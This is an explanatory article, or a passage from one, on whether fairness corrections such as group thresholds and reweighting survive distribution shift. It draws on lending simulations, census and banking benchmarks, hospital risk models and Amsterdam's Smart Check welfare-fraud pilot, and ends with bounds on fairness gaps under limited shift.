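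Demographic parity can cause active harm, especially if the disadvantaged group is small, because the bank then loses little by lending to that group at almost the rate it prefers for the majority. Equality of opportunity can also cause active harm, but it can instead reduce lending to the disadvantaged group if that group starts with fewer approvals but a higher true positive rate.

Liu and colleagues tested this on the 2003 credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had used, comparing Black and white borrowers. When a default cost the bank four times what it gained from a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers, while equality of opportunity and plain profit maximization did not. When a default cost ten times the gain, no criterion caused active harm, because the bank lent so cautiously that even equalizing acceptance rates did not lead it to make harmful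 loans.

These conclusions depend on numbers that Liu and colleagues assumed. If a default lowered the borrower's score by 75 points instead of 150, a loan to someone with a 60% chance of repaying would raise their expected score by 15 points instead of lowering it by 15. If refusals lowered scores by 20 points, that person would be better off with the loan even with the 150-point penalty. Fairness criteria also cause harm in fewer cases when the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores and so lends the group too little.

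Whether the thresholds stay fair depends less on the direction of the change in scores than on whether the change differs between groups. If the lender's decisions raise scores in one group and lower them in the other, while each score still implies the same chance of repaying, the lender has caused a covariate shift. Its old thresholds will then generally fail both demographic parity and equality of opportunity. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, therefore treats the credit-score model as a case of performative prediction.

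Newer work finds that such responses can also favour fairness. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) use a similar model to study when a fairer policy also benefits the lender. One version of fairness they consider reduces the burden on the worst-off group without lowering any group's acceptance rate. Giving it enough weight benefits both sides if disadvantaged applicants at the lender's break-even point become less costly to the lender after a loan than after a refusal. If fairness means equal burdens, the lender's gain on the disadvantaged group must also exceed its loss on the other. However, a lender's gain does not prove that borrowers are better off, because a lender that counts only its mistakes can benefit when applicants become less creditworthy.

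*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) accounts for long-term effects during training. Its algorithm keeps the probability of returning a model with an unfair delayed impact at or below a level the user chooses.

People may also change their behaviour because they know the rule. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) criticizes earlier frameworks for ignoring how these strategic responses alter the dynamics, though some worst-case bounds on lost fairness do cover them. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, the response is useful because, once randomized post-processing has equalized error rates, changing the stakes of the decision can produce predictive parity too. By Chouldechova's formula, this can work for an imperfect model only if the response equalizes prevalence across groups.

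### Refitting on the lender's own loans

Selective labels can make it harmful to refit regularly for a changing population. In the earlier example, the two groups are identical and their creditworthy applicants score from 0.4 to 0.9. Here the applicants never change, and each year the lender sets its thresholds for a TPR of 0.80 on the previous year's repaid loans.

| Fit | Threshold, A | Threshold, B | TPR on past loans, both groups | Real TPR, A | Real TPR, B |
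|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 2nd | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| 3rd | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| 5th | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

Each fit discards the lowest-scoring fifth of the borrowers who repaid. The reported rates stay equal at 0.80, but the lender eventually refuses about three quarters of the good borrowers in group A and four fifths in group B. The real gap shrinks from 16 points to 7 only because very few people get loans. Keeping older loans in the data would slow the rise in refusals.

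Retraining the whole model carries the same risk. Earlier theory on performative prediction shows that repeated retraining settles on a stable model, meaning the best model for the population it produces, provided the population reacts weakly enough to each change. This assumes that the lender sees every applicant's outcome. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that retraining only on accepted applicants can end as far from the stable model as the range of possible models allows, even if the population does not react at all. In the paper's counterexample, every applicant would repay, but the model accepts only the 10% who have a certain feature. They all repay, so retraining makes the model rely on that feature as heavily as it can.

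Valdrighi and colleagues propose that the lender assume the worst about refused applicants, within limits set by the outcomes of similar accepted applicants. This relies on similar applicants having similar chances of repaying. In a simulated loan market with a penalty for unequal acceptance rates, the method came closer to the stable model over 400 rounds of retraining than the other methods without full access to outcomes. It needs a figure for how quickly the chance of repaying can change as applicants become less similar. Under a strict threshold, the lender cannot learn that figure from accepted applicants alone, so in one experiment the researchers estimated it from a small set of applicants accepted at random.

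## How have fairness corrections done when tested on shifted data?

Real shifts combine different types of shift, so only tests on real data can show how much a correction degrades. Few researchers have fitted group thresholds in one place or year and then tested them on people from another. The largest such test uses American census surveys, and its results for shifts between places were very different from those for shifts over time.

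### Thresholds across states and years

Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, built prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, which goes to about 3.5 million households a year. The main task is to predict whether a working adult earns more than $50,000. For each state, they trained a model and set thresholds so that it predicted high income for the same share of each racial group. They then applied each model and its thresholds, unchanged, to the other 49 states.

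The gap in acceptance rates varied substantially from state to state, and thresholds that achieved parity in one state could fail to achieve it in another. Equality of opportunity was just as unpredictable. The researchers repeated the parity test on four other tasks, such as predicting who has a job or a long commute, and found similar results.

For the test over time, everything was fitted on national data from 2014 and applied to each year up to 2018. With group thresholds, and with the pre-processing and in-processing methods tested, accuracy fell slightly but the gap in acceptance rates stayed essentially constant. The gap in true positive rates barely changed either.

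Ding and colleagues left open why fairness was more stable over time than across states. Part of the reason may be that several features differed more than incomes between states but changed less than incomes over time, as Chen and colleagues found in census records. A model given the same jobs and hours accepts the same people even as wages rise, so parity holds while accuracy drops. This doesn't explain why the true positive rates were stable, since a concept shift can change them. The shift may have been small, because the American economy grew steadily from 2014 to 2018 and national figures average out local changes.

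They also compared one national correction with separate models and thresholds for each state. The gap is the national acceptance rate for white people minus the rate for Black people.

| | Accuracy | National gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| National model, no correction | 81.7% | 17.7 |
| National model and thresholds | 79.2% | 0.3 |
| Separate models and thresholds for each state | 80.2% | −0.6 |

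The national thresholds look excellent here, but 0.3 is an average that can hide larger gaps in individual states. Combined rates can also show a gap when no state has one. Suppose one state accepts 50% of both groups and another accepts 30% of both. If 60% of white people and 40% of Black people live in the first state, the combined acceptance rates are 42% and 38%.

In studies of lending, results were less stable over time. *FEAMOE* (2022) trained neural networks on single past years of American mortgage data and tested them on later years. Networks trained on older data were generally less accurate and had larger fairness gaps. Training on a mix of all the earlier years didn't help. None of these networks used post-processing, so the result applies to the models' own fairness gaps, not to thresholds set by post-processing.

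Castelnovo, Malandri and colleagues trained three fairness algorithms on banking data in 2021. A year after deployment, the data had drifted for some groups and the algorithms no longer satisfied demographic parity, according to *Is It Still Fair?* (Deho, Bewong and colleagues, 2025). That paper does not name the algorithms, so the result may not apply to group thresholds. It also cites a 2023 study by Gardner and others that found almost no loss of fairness when models moved between educational institutions, but those models had no fairness correction.

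### Seven corrections on five datasets

Deho and colleagues compared seven fairness algorithms on ten fairness measures. Two are post-processing methods described earlier, the equalized-odds method of Hardt and colleagues and the calibrated version by Pleiss and colleagues. Three are pre-processing methods: one removes features, one reweights the training records, and one applies a repair map to the features. The other two are in-processing methods. Prejudice Remover penalizes a model during training if its predictions depend on group, while adversarial debiasing penalizes it if a second model can identify the group from those predictions.

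They combined each pre-processing and post-processing method with four standard types of model. Together with the two in-processing methods, this made 22 corrected models, eight of them post-processed.

| Dataset | Records | Groups | Source | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students on course NWF | 1,427 | citizenship | earliest years, from 2015 | the years just before the pandemic; 2020 |
| Students on course ITF | 1,246 | citizenship | as above | as above |
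| Bank fraud | 319,672 | age | first three months | two later months |
| Adult (census income) | 45,063 | sex | original data | two altered copies |
| COMPAS | 6,172 | race | original data | two altered copies |

To measure fairness without a shift, they divided the source data into fifths, trained on four and tested on the remaining one. They repeated this for every fifth in each of 40 random shuffles, for 200 runs in total. To measure fairness with a shift, they drew 200 bootstrap samples from the source, trained a model on each and tested it on both targets. A bootstrap sample repeats some records and leaves out about 37% of them, so the models in the shifted test learned from fewer distinct people. This could account for a small part of any difference between the two sets of results.

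None of the 22 models consistently kept both its fairness and its predictive performance across the datasets and measures. The paper shows the scores of the two post-processing methods only in bar charts, so it gives no exact figure for how much either one lost. The same correction could also favour one group or the other depending on the type of underlying model.

The ranking of methods also changed over time. On course ITF, boosted trees trained on repaired features had the largest gap in predicted pass rates both in the source data and just before the pandemic, but the smallest in 2020.

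A reversal like this can happen even if the model hasn't improved. Suppose one correction leaves group A's acceptance rate ten points above group B's, and another makes the two rates equal. If drift then raises group B's rate by ten points under both corrections, the first now gives equal rates and the second puts group B ten points ahead.

### Why the amount of drift predicted so little

Deho and colleagues also asked whether drift could predict unfairness. They measured the drift in each group's features using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which ranges from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (the greatest possible difference). They then compared the groups' average drift over the six most important features.

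On course NWF, again with boosted trees and repaired features, the less privileged group had drifted further than the other by 0.15 just before the pandemic and by 0.20 in 2020. Yet the equalized-odds gap fell from 0.07 to 0.05 between those periods. The difference between the groups' overall error rates changed sign, from −0.06 to 0.07.

This can happen because Jensen–Shannon distance measures the size of a shift but not its direction. For the lender that approved the top 40% of a group, a rise of 0.2 standard deviations in scores took the acceptance rate to 48%. A fall of 0.2 would have given the same distance but reduced the rate to 33%. A lender could learn more by counting how many applicants have crossed the threshold, which doesn't require outcome data.

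Drift was still useful as a warning. On course NWF, important features such as quiz activity and the time of the last login drifted a lot, and the gap on one of the ten measures reached 28 points. In the bank data, the four most important features hardly drifted, and the models showed little unfairness. Deho and colleagues conclude that large drift in important features, with a big difference between groups, is likely to increase unfairness, but that the size and direction of the unfairness can't be inferred from those of the drift. The evidence for this lack of correlation is weak because each dataset had only two targets.

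### How much the drift resembled real drift

The Adult and COMPAS datasets have no dates, so Deho and colleagues created the drift themselves. They changed important features by each feature's average times a number between 0 and 3, plus a small constant. If weekly working hours average 40, they could change by 120 hours. If each person's recorded outcome stays the same, this also changes how hours relate to income, so it is a concept shift rather than the covariate shift the researchers set out to examine.

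Adult is an unusual dataset. Ding and colleagues point out that its $50,000 cut-off was at the 76th percentile of incomes in 1994, but at the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. Because so few people in those two groups earned more than that, a simple model is correct for about 93% of women, compared with 85% of people overall. When they lowered the cut-off to around $25,000, fairness corrections reduced accuracy much more.

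The bank data are synthetic, generated from real records, so their drift is only as realistic as the generator. The student data are real but scarce. Course ITF averages about 200 students a year. If the test for 2020 had 100 students in each group and the model predicted that 80% of them would pass, the 95% margin of error on the gap would be 11 points. The error bars in the charts measure variation between the 200 training runs and don't include this uncertainty. More runs would make them smaller even if the number of tested students stayed the same.

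Deho and colleagues also assumed covariate shift because they had too little data to test for it. The assumption is doubtful for 2020, when teaching moved online. Students had to log in more often just to attend, so a given number of logins may no longer have implied the same chance of passing.

### Is post-processing sturdier than other methods?

Deho and colleagues found that Prejudice Remover, an in-processing method, was relatively robust. This partly contradicts *Through the Data Management Lens* (Islam, Fariha and colleagues, 2021), which found that post-processing was the most robust type. The two studies may not have measured the same thing.

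Islam and colleagues tested 18 variants of 13 methods by putting errors into the COMPAS training data for half of the African-American defendants and 10% of everyone else. One version swapped people's ages with their numbers of prior convictions. Another rescaled the conviction counts and added noise to the ages. In a third, race and reoffending were missing from some records, and standard software filled them in.

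Errors in age and convictions did not significantly affect the fairness of the post-processing methods. Errors in race and reoffending reduced these methods' accuracy by 2–5% and their scores on the fairness measures they targeted by 5–10%. Most pre-processing and in-processing methods lost 5–10% of their accuracy under all types of error. Those that targeted equal error rates also lost 8–20% on their fairness measure, while those that targeted demographic parity usually lost less than 5%.

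The source and target data in this experiment differed because of errors in the records, while the people stayed the same. Post-processing uses only a model's outputs, group membership and recorded outcomes, so a wrong age can affect it only through the model. This doesn't protect post-processing when the population changes and the outputs have a new distribution.

The studies also tested different in-processing methods. Islam and colleagues left out Prejudice Remover because they considered it "empirically inferior", so their results cannot contradict the finding that it was robust.

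Deho and colleagues' main example of that finding is the bank data, where Prejudice Remover had almost perfect equalized odds in every period. But the important features there hardly drifted, so the data were a mild test. Fraud is also rare. If 1% of applications are fraudulent, a model that never flags any has equal error rates in all groups and scores 0.985 on weighted F1, the study's measure of predictive performance. Near-perfect fairness with little loss of performance is therefore weak evidence that a model is useful. The researchers report similar results on other datasets, which would be stronger evidence where the drift was real and large.

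*Where to Intervene?* (2026), a newer benchmark, supports the findings of Islam and colleagues. It tests fairness methods on synthetic records produced under differential privacy, which adds noise to protect individuals' data. Post-processing remained reliable, while pre-processing and in-processing were more fragile. In the main experiments, however, post-processing used real held-out records, so the correction itself was not tested under shift. The researchers repeated those experiments with privacy-protected records to check whether this advantage explained the result. They still recommend post-processing for users who want to preserve accuracy.

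Both benchmarks that favour post-processing damaged the training data, while the study that favours Prejudice Remover used later or altered targets. An organisation therefore has some reason to prefer post-processing if its feature records are unreliable, but not if it expects its population to change. The evidence for any alternative in that case is weak.

### What same-distribution tests leave out

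Comparing methods on unshifted data can't establish how well fairness corrections hold under shift, because it may hide the benefit of methods designed for a changed target population. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, prove this for fair representation learning, which trains a model to leave group information out of its internal summary of each case.

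They separate features caused by the condition the model should detect, such as the appearance of a skin lesion, from features caused by group membership, such as skin colour. They call data unbiased if skin colour adds nothing to the prediction once the lesion's appearance is known.

The proof starts from the fact that an ordinary model uses skin colour only if it helps prediction in the training data, so the method has something to remove only if those data are biased. Removing it loses no predictive information only if skin colour is useless for prediction in the test data, which means that those data are unbiased. If both sets come from one distribution, either both are biased and the method loses useful information, or both are unbiased and it has nothing to remove.

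Jones and colleagues tested fair representation learning on five sets of medical images. When the training and test data came from the same distribution, the method never clearly improved accuracy for either group. They then biased one group's training data by dropping cases, corrupting images or changing labels, and tested on unaltered images. The method helped the disadvantaged group only when that group's training images had been corrupted and a model could easily tell the groups apart. In the other cases it brought little benefit, and it substantially reduced accuracy where the groups were hard to tell apart.

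The theorem doesn't cover post-processing, but it affects how to read the success of group thresholds in Cruz and Hardt's comparison, whose main tests also drew training and test data from the same distribution. A method that ignores a misleading signal does worse in such a test and can recover the loss only in a target where the signal has disappeared. The ranking is therefore good evidence about an unchanged population but weak evidence about a changed one. Better evidence is hard to get because, as Jones and colleagues note, a proper test needs biased training data and an unbiased target, and anyone who had unbiased data could simply train on them.

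### When the fitting procedure creates the shift

Thresholds can also fail on new people from the same population if the analyst fits them on the wrong records. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested ThresholdOptimizer, the group-threshold tool in the open-source package Fairlearn, in eight evaluations from seven data sources. In the main experiments, Narla fitted the thresholds on the model's training records, as in the package's documented examples.

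Fitting thresholds on the training records works badly for random forests, which fit those records almost perfectly. Their scores are much more extreme on those records than for new people, so the distribution of scores changes as soon as the thresholds are used on new people. Narla repeated the test with thresholds fitted on a held-out quarter of the training data.

| Random forest's gap in acceptance rates | No correction | Thresholds from training records | Thresholds from held-out records |
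|---|---|---|---|
| Maths students, by sex | 0.235 | 0.363 | 0.007 |
| Health survey, by race | 0.089 | 0.253 | 0.037 |

The health survey deserves more weight because it has 15,830 records, while the maths student data has only 395. Logistic regression and boosted trees overfit less, and for these models, thresholds chosen on held-out records reduced the gap less than thresholds chosen on the training records did.

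Very small groups can also make a sound correction look like a failure. The COMPAS test data contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and the gap between the highest and lowest group depended on them. Thresholds reduced the gap in nine of the 14 combinations of dataset and model that started with a gap above 0.2, and in 13 when Narla ignored groups with fewer than 30 test records. Where the original gap was below 0.05, thresholds widened it in three of four cases, for example from 0.009 to 0.031 on farm loans.

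An organisation that sees a large gap soon after deployment should therefore check its fitting records and group sizes before blaming a changed population. The only shift in Narla's study is simulated, and Narla did not test thresholds on a real later population. The simulation moves each gap 60% of the way back to its uncorrected value, so the size of the loss was an assumption.

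## What happened to group rates in hospitals and a welfare office?

Records from hospitals and a welfare office show group rates shifting, but none of these cases is a clean test of post-processing. The largest hospital study used one threshold for everyone, and Amsterdam's welfare office corrected its training data instead of its thresholds. A smaller hospital study did post-process its predictions, but it compared patients in different wards rather than earlier patients with later ones.

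### Ten years of surgery

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, studied 1,739,666 operations at US veterans' hospitals from 2013 to 2023. They trained three random forests on cases from 2013 to predict death, pneumonia and unplanned readmission within 30 days. The inputs came from a risk calculator that American surgeons use, and did not include race. Each model used a single threshold for all patients, with no fairness correction. The researchers tested the models on each quarter's patients from 2014 onwards. The study used old records, so the predictions could not affect anyone's care.

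A patient who scores above the threshold counts as high risk, so a false positive is a false alarm and a low true positive rate means missed cases. Some gaps between groups were already large on held-out cases from 2013.

| Gap in 2013, in percentage points | Death | Readmission | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Black minus white patients | +2.0 | −0.5 | +1.3 |
| Accuracy, women minus men | +12.5 | +9.6 | +9.0 |
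| TPR, women minus men | +8.6 | −13.8 | −17.9 |

Women had fewer complications than men, so their scores probably tended to be lower. When both groups share a threshold, lower scores lead to fewer false alarms and more missed cases, even without a population shift. Deaths look like an exception, but the 95% interval for the TPR gap in deaths is wide, from −22.5 to +21.5 points.

Accuracy is a poor guide to missed cases here. Only 2.3% of patients developed pneumonia in 2013, so the model's accuracy was 0.023 × TPR + 0.977 × (1 − FPR), and accuracy gaps between groups come almost entirely from differences in false alarm rates. The pneumonia model was nine percentage points more accurate for women than for men, although it missed a much larger share of women's pneumonias.

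All three models became less accurate over the decade. In the readmission model, the gap between Black and white patients stayed stable. In the pneumonia model, accuracy and specificity (1 − FPR) fell in both groups, but faster among Black patients, and the gap grew. The model was slightly more accurate for Black patients at first, so their advantage probably disappeared and then reversed. The gaps in accuracy and specificity between women and men widened in all three models.

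Some calibration gaps narrowed over the same years. In the pneumonia model, the gap between men and women narrowed because the average distance between predicted and actual risk grew for men and stayed stable for women. This helped neither group, yet an auditor who measured calibration would have concluded that the model was getting fairer between the sexes, while one who measured accuracy would have concluded the opposite.

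If only prevalence had shifted within groups, specificity would have stayed the same, so something else must have changed too. Recorded illnesses may no longer have indicated the same risk. Renal failure was recorded in 14.6% of the later cases, compared with 11.5% in 2013, yet readmissions became rarer and the death rate hardly changed. If hospitals had begun to record milder illness, or to treat illness better, a model from 2013 would have raised more false alarms. Davis and colleagues did not try to separate these causes.

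Group thresholds fitted in 2013 would have applied to the same patients. The gaps between groups could have been smaller at first, but false alarms could still have risen faster in one group than in the other.

The study is large, but its evidence on missed cases is much weaker. It covers about 3,700 operations on women per quarter. About 1% of all patients died, and the rate was lower among women. The mortality model's TPR for women in any quarter is therefore based on fewer than 37 deaths, so its margin of error is at least 13 percentage points. Small numbers are also why Davis and colleagues compared only Black and white patients.

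Small samples can also make a model look fair. *P-WIN deployment* (2026) describes a system that warns of critical deterioration in a children's intensive care unit. The system caught 83% of these events among white patients and 57% among Black patients. In the study, this counts as fair because the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.07). But the 95% interval for Black patients runs from 33% to 81%, about as wide as one would expect from only 16 events. The data are compatible with both equal rates and a very large gap.

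### When hospitals update their models

Keeping an old model unchanged is rarely a good option. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found substantial drift among patients at an Australian hospital over six years. Davis and colleagues also tested a version of each surgical model with automatic updates. Their software monitored calibration across the whole population and recalibrated a model when its calibration got worse. It recalibrated the mortality model twice, the readmission model six times and the pneumonia model four times.

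| Model and gap | Without updates | With updates |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission, accuracy by sex | widened | returned to near its initial size |
| Death, accuracy by sex | widened | widened less |
| Pneumonia, accuracy by sex | widened | no clear difference |
| Pneumonia, accuracy by race | widened | still widened, though both groups gained accuracy |
| Pneumonia, calibration by sex | narrowed | stayed stable, and so ended up larger than without updates |

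Recalibration passes every patient's score through the same function. If the function keeps patients in the same order, it affects yes/no decisions just as moving the shared threshold would. It cannot adjust one group separately, so any change in the gap is a side effect. The updates also mostly reflected the men's data, since men made up ten of every eleven cases. For readmission, the updates restored overall accuracy but pushed TPR below its 2013 level, so the model missed a larger share of the patients who came back than it had in 2013.

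Full retraining can change a model much more than recalibration. In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) compared four retraining strategies on about 11,300 weekly records from 496 participants under 20 in clinical trials of type 1 diabetes. The models predicted which weeks would include more than three long episodes of very high blood sugar. The researchers divided each of four datasets into six batches by date and retrained the model as each batch arrived. None of the models had a fairness correction.

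| Average gap in TPR between groups | No retraining | Latest batch only | Random sample of past data | All past data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Age | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Caregiver's education | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Household income | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Retraining on all past data gave smaller gaps than no retraining for every attribute. For sex, retraining on the latest batch alone had the smallest average gap of the four strategies, which doesn't support Bilionis and colleagues' conclusion that this strategy consistently made disparities worse.

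The differences between strategies may be mostly noise. The datasets had 99 to 181 participants each, so an average batch had 17 to 30 patients, split between two groups. Two groups of ten patients with the same true rate of 50% would show an average absolute gap of about 0.18 by chance, because errors in opposite directions do not cancel. Each patient contributed several weeks, which reduces the noise somewhat, but weeks from the same patient tend to be alike. The models were also weak, with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.59 to 0.65, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

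A hospital that retrains a post-processed model has to fit its group thresholds again each time, even if the population stays the same. Each threshold is a cut-off on one particular model's scores, and a retrained model has different scores. In the diabetes data, up to 7% of predictions changed from one retraining to the next.

### A correction carried from one ward to another

Schrouff and colleagues come closest to a direct test. Every part of the data shifted between their American and Colombian dermatology patients. They also tested how such a shift affects a fairness correction in their other model, which predicted long stays in a Boston hospital's intensive care units.

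The model's accuracy differed by up to about seven percentage points between age groups, both in the general units that supplied its training data and in the cardiac units. The researchers post-processed its predictions for equalized odds across age groups, using only patients from the general units. In those units, this cut the equalized-odds gap to 0.00001 and the largest accuracy gap to 0.8 points.

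When they applied the same correction to the cardiac units, the equalized-odds gap rose from 0.05 to 0.16, and the largest accuracy gap grew to 11.4 points. A separate correction for demographic parity also brought the demographic-parity gap to 0.00001 in the general units, but in the cardiac units the gap was 0.078 with the correction, slightly larger than without it.

The pattern of errors suggests why the correction backfired. Before post-processing, the model served patients aged 45 to 64 poorly in the general units but favoured them in the cardiac units. A correction that helped this age group in the general units would probably have added to its advantage in the cardiac units, much as an outdated repair map overcorrects when a group's disadvantage has disappeared.

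This is strong evidence that a nearly perfect result on the source can coexist with harm in the target, but weaker evidence about how often that happens, because Schrouff and colleagues tested one post-processing algorithm at one hospital and chose units whose patients were admitted for different reasons. The patients in a general unit would probably change less from one year to the next.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

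In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit applicants at home, so a false positive harms the applicant. According to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, the model scored each application on 15 features, excluding nationality and sex, and flagged every application with a score above 0.56.

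The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The selective labels problem arises again here because the training data covered people the city had already chosen to investigate. City officials also admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation.

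For its fairness criterion, the city chose the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports calls this the false positive share. It is related to FPR by

false positive share = (1 − π) × FPR

where π is the share of the group's applications that deserve investigation. The measure has a practical advantage, since the city needs to check only the flagged applications to calculate it. But it depends on prevalence, so a prevalence shift can upset it even when FPR stays the same.

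Before the model went live, the city ran it on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. In this pre-pilot, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Caseworkers had the opposite tendencies, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often.

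Lighthouse Reports gives these rates for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not merit investigation (FPR) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged (1 − PPV) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the last measure, the model treated Dutch applicants worse. City officials rejected that measure because they thought it reflected the efficiency of the predictions more than the burden on vulnerable groups.

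The city then corrected the model with a pre-processing method, reweighting the training data. Among the cases labelled investigation worthy, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. It did the reverse among the other cases. On the pre-pilot data, the retrained model had nearly equal false positive shares for the two groups, but the PPV gap grew, and so did the difference in FPR between full-time parents and other applicants.

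At this point, city officials wrote in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected that equal treatment by nationality would not rule out bias against, for example, women with a migration background.

The pilot ran from June to August 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. (The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, lists April as the starting month.) The bias reversed in the pilot. The model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and it was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also sent more people for investigation, although the city had wanted fewer, and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

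### Why the bias reversed

The threshold explains part of the failure. Lighthouse Reports found a much higher ratio of false positives to false negatives in the pilot than before, which suggests that the threshold of 0.56 was too low. If half of the training cases deserved investigation, a calibrated score of 0.56 meant odds of 1.27. If only 7% of real applications deserved it, then by Bayes' rule the odds for the same file would be 1.27 × 0.07/0.93 = 0.096, or a probability of about 9%. The 7% is only the share that caseworkers flagged, so the true share is uncertain. A higher threshold would have meant fewer investigations, but the low one does not by itself explain why the gap changed direction.

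A change in prevalence probably doesn't explain the reversal by nationality either. The table's rates imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the others in those data deserved investigation. If reweighting had equalized the false positive shares at those prevalences, the FPR would have been about 30% higher for non-Dutch applicants than for Dutch applicants, because a smaller share of non-Dutch applications was blameless. If prevalence had then fallen to the same low level in both groups, non-Dutch applicants would have had the higher false positive share, but in the pilot Dutch applicants had the higher share.

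Alternatively, the applicants may have changed in other ways. If non-Dutch applicants' files no longer drew so many undeserved flags in 2023, the reweighted model would have over-corrected. But the city had never tried to correct for sex, so this would not directly explain why women rather than men were now at a disadvantage.

The labelling may also have changed. In the pre-pilot, experts re-examined applications knowing that their answers would not affect the cases, while in the pilot, staff judged live cases. If staff accepted the model's flags more readily for some groups than for others, the measured false positives would have changed even with the same model and applicants. There is no direct evidence of this, but it is hard to rule out because the label is subjective.

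Chance is a plausible explanation because the pilot was small. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. If the rate for women was 22% higher, the model wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates would run from 0.92 to 1.61, which includes 1, meaning no difference. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the interval would run from 1.01 to 1.47 and just exclude 1. Unequal group sizes, which are likely for nationality, would widen the intervals. Lighthouse Reports found reversals for most of the groups it compared, which is harder to attribute to chance, though these groups contain many of the same people.

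According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's own evaluation found that the model seemed to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but it could not determine whether the model discriminated. Lighthouse Reports objects that the city had no caseworker results from the same period to compare with the model's, because the model had fully replaced the old process during the pilot. But the Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model.

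Lighthouse Reports' evidence has limits too. European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists sent their tests to officials, who ran them on the real data and returned only totals (*The Limits of Ethical AI*). The journalists had to trust those totals, though they saw no sign of tampering. They were more concerned that the city could not reproduce its split between training and test data. The city's figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in its earlier bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the overall findings were the same.

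Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. Some of the team had wanted to test it for about another year. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, whose decisions were also biased against women and Dutch nationals, according to the city's analysis.

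## Can fairness be guaranteed in advance for a shift of limited size?

An analyst who assumes a limit on how much the population will change can calculate, before deployment, the largest gap in rates between groups that could result. Nobody can guarantee equal rates under every possible change.

Chen and colleagues worked out the general form of this calculation. The analyst sets a limit on how far each group's distribution may move from the source, using some chosen measure of distance. The calculation then finds the target distribution that makes the gap as large as possible within both limits. The analyst doesn't have to predict how the population will change, which may depend on the economy or on how people respond to the rule.

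Finding the adversary's best choice can be hard, so Chen and colleagues also give a simpler upper limit. Let B be a group's budget, and let L be the most that the worst gap can grow for each unit of shift in that group. Then

gap in target ≤ gap in source + L_A × B_A + L_B × B_B

This is a Lipschitz bound, a limit based on a maximum rate of change, L. If the growth slows as the shift gets larger, the analyst needs to know L only at the source.

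### Demographic parity when prevalence changes

Group-conditional prevalence shift gives the simplest version. TPR and FPR stay fixed, so when a group's prevalence changes by at most B, its acceptance rate changes by at most B × |TPR − FPR|. The gap between two groups can grow by no more than the two changes added together:

gap in target ≤ gap in source + B_A × |TPR_A − FPR_A| + B_B × |TPR_B − FPR_B|

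The example lender approves half of each group, and TPR − FPR is 0.60 in group A and 0.50 in group B. If it allows for prevalence to change by five percentage points in group A and ten in group B, the bound is 0 + 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.08, or eight percentage points.

| Change in prevalence, A | Change in prevalence, B | Acceptance rate, A | Acceptance rate, B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
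| −5 points | +10 points | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| +5 points | −10 points | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| +5 points | +10 points | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| −5 points | −10 points | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.02 |

The gap reaches the bound when the groups move in opposite directions. When both move the same way, as they probably would in a recession, the bound is far too high. Chen and colleagues found the same in a simulated population, where the bound was close to the real change only if the groups' acceptance rates moved apart. A lender that assumes the two prevalences never move in opposite directions could lower its worst case from eight points to five. The five-point case occurs when group B shifts by its whole budget and group A doesn't change.

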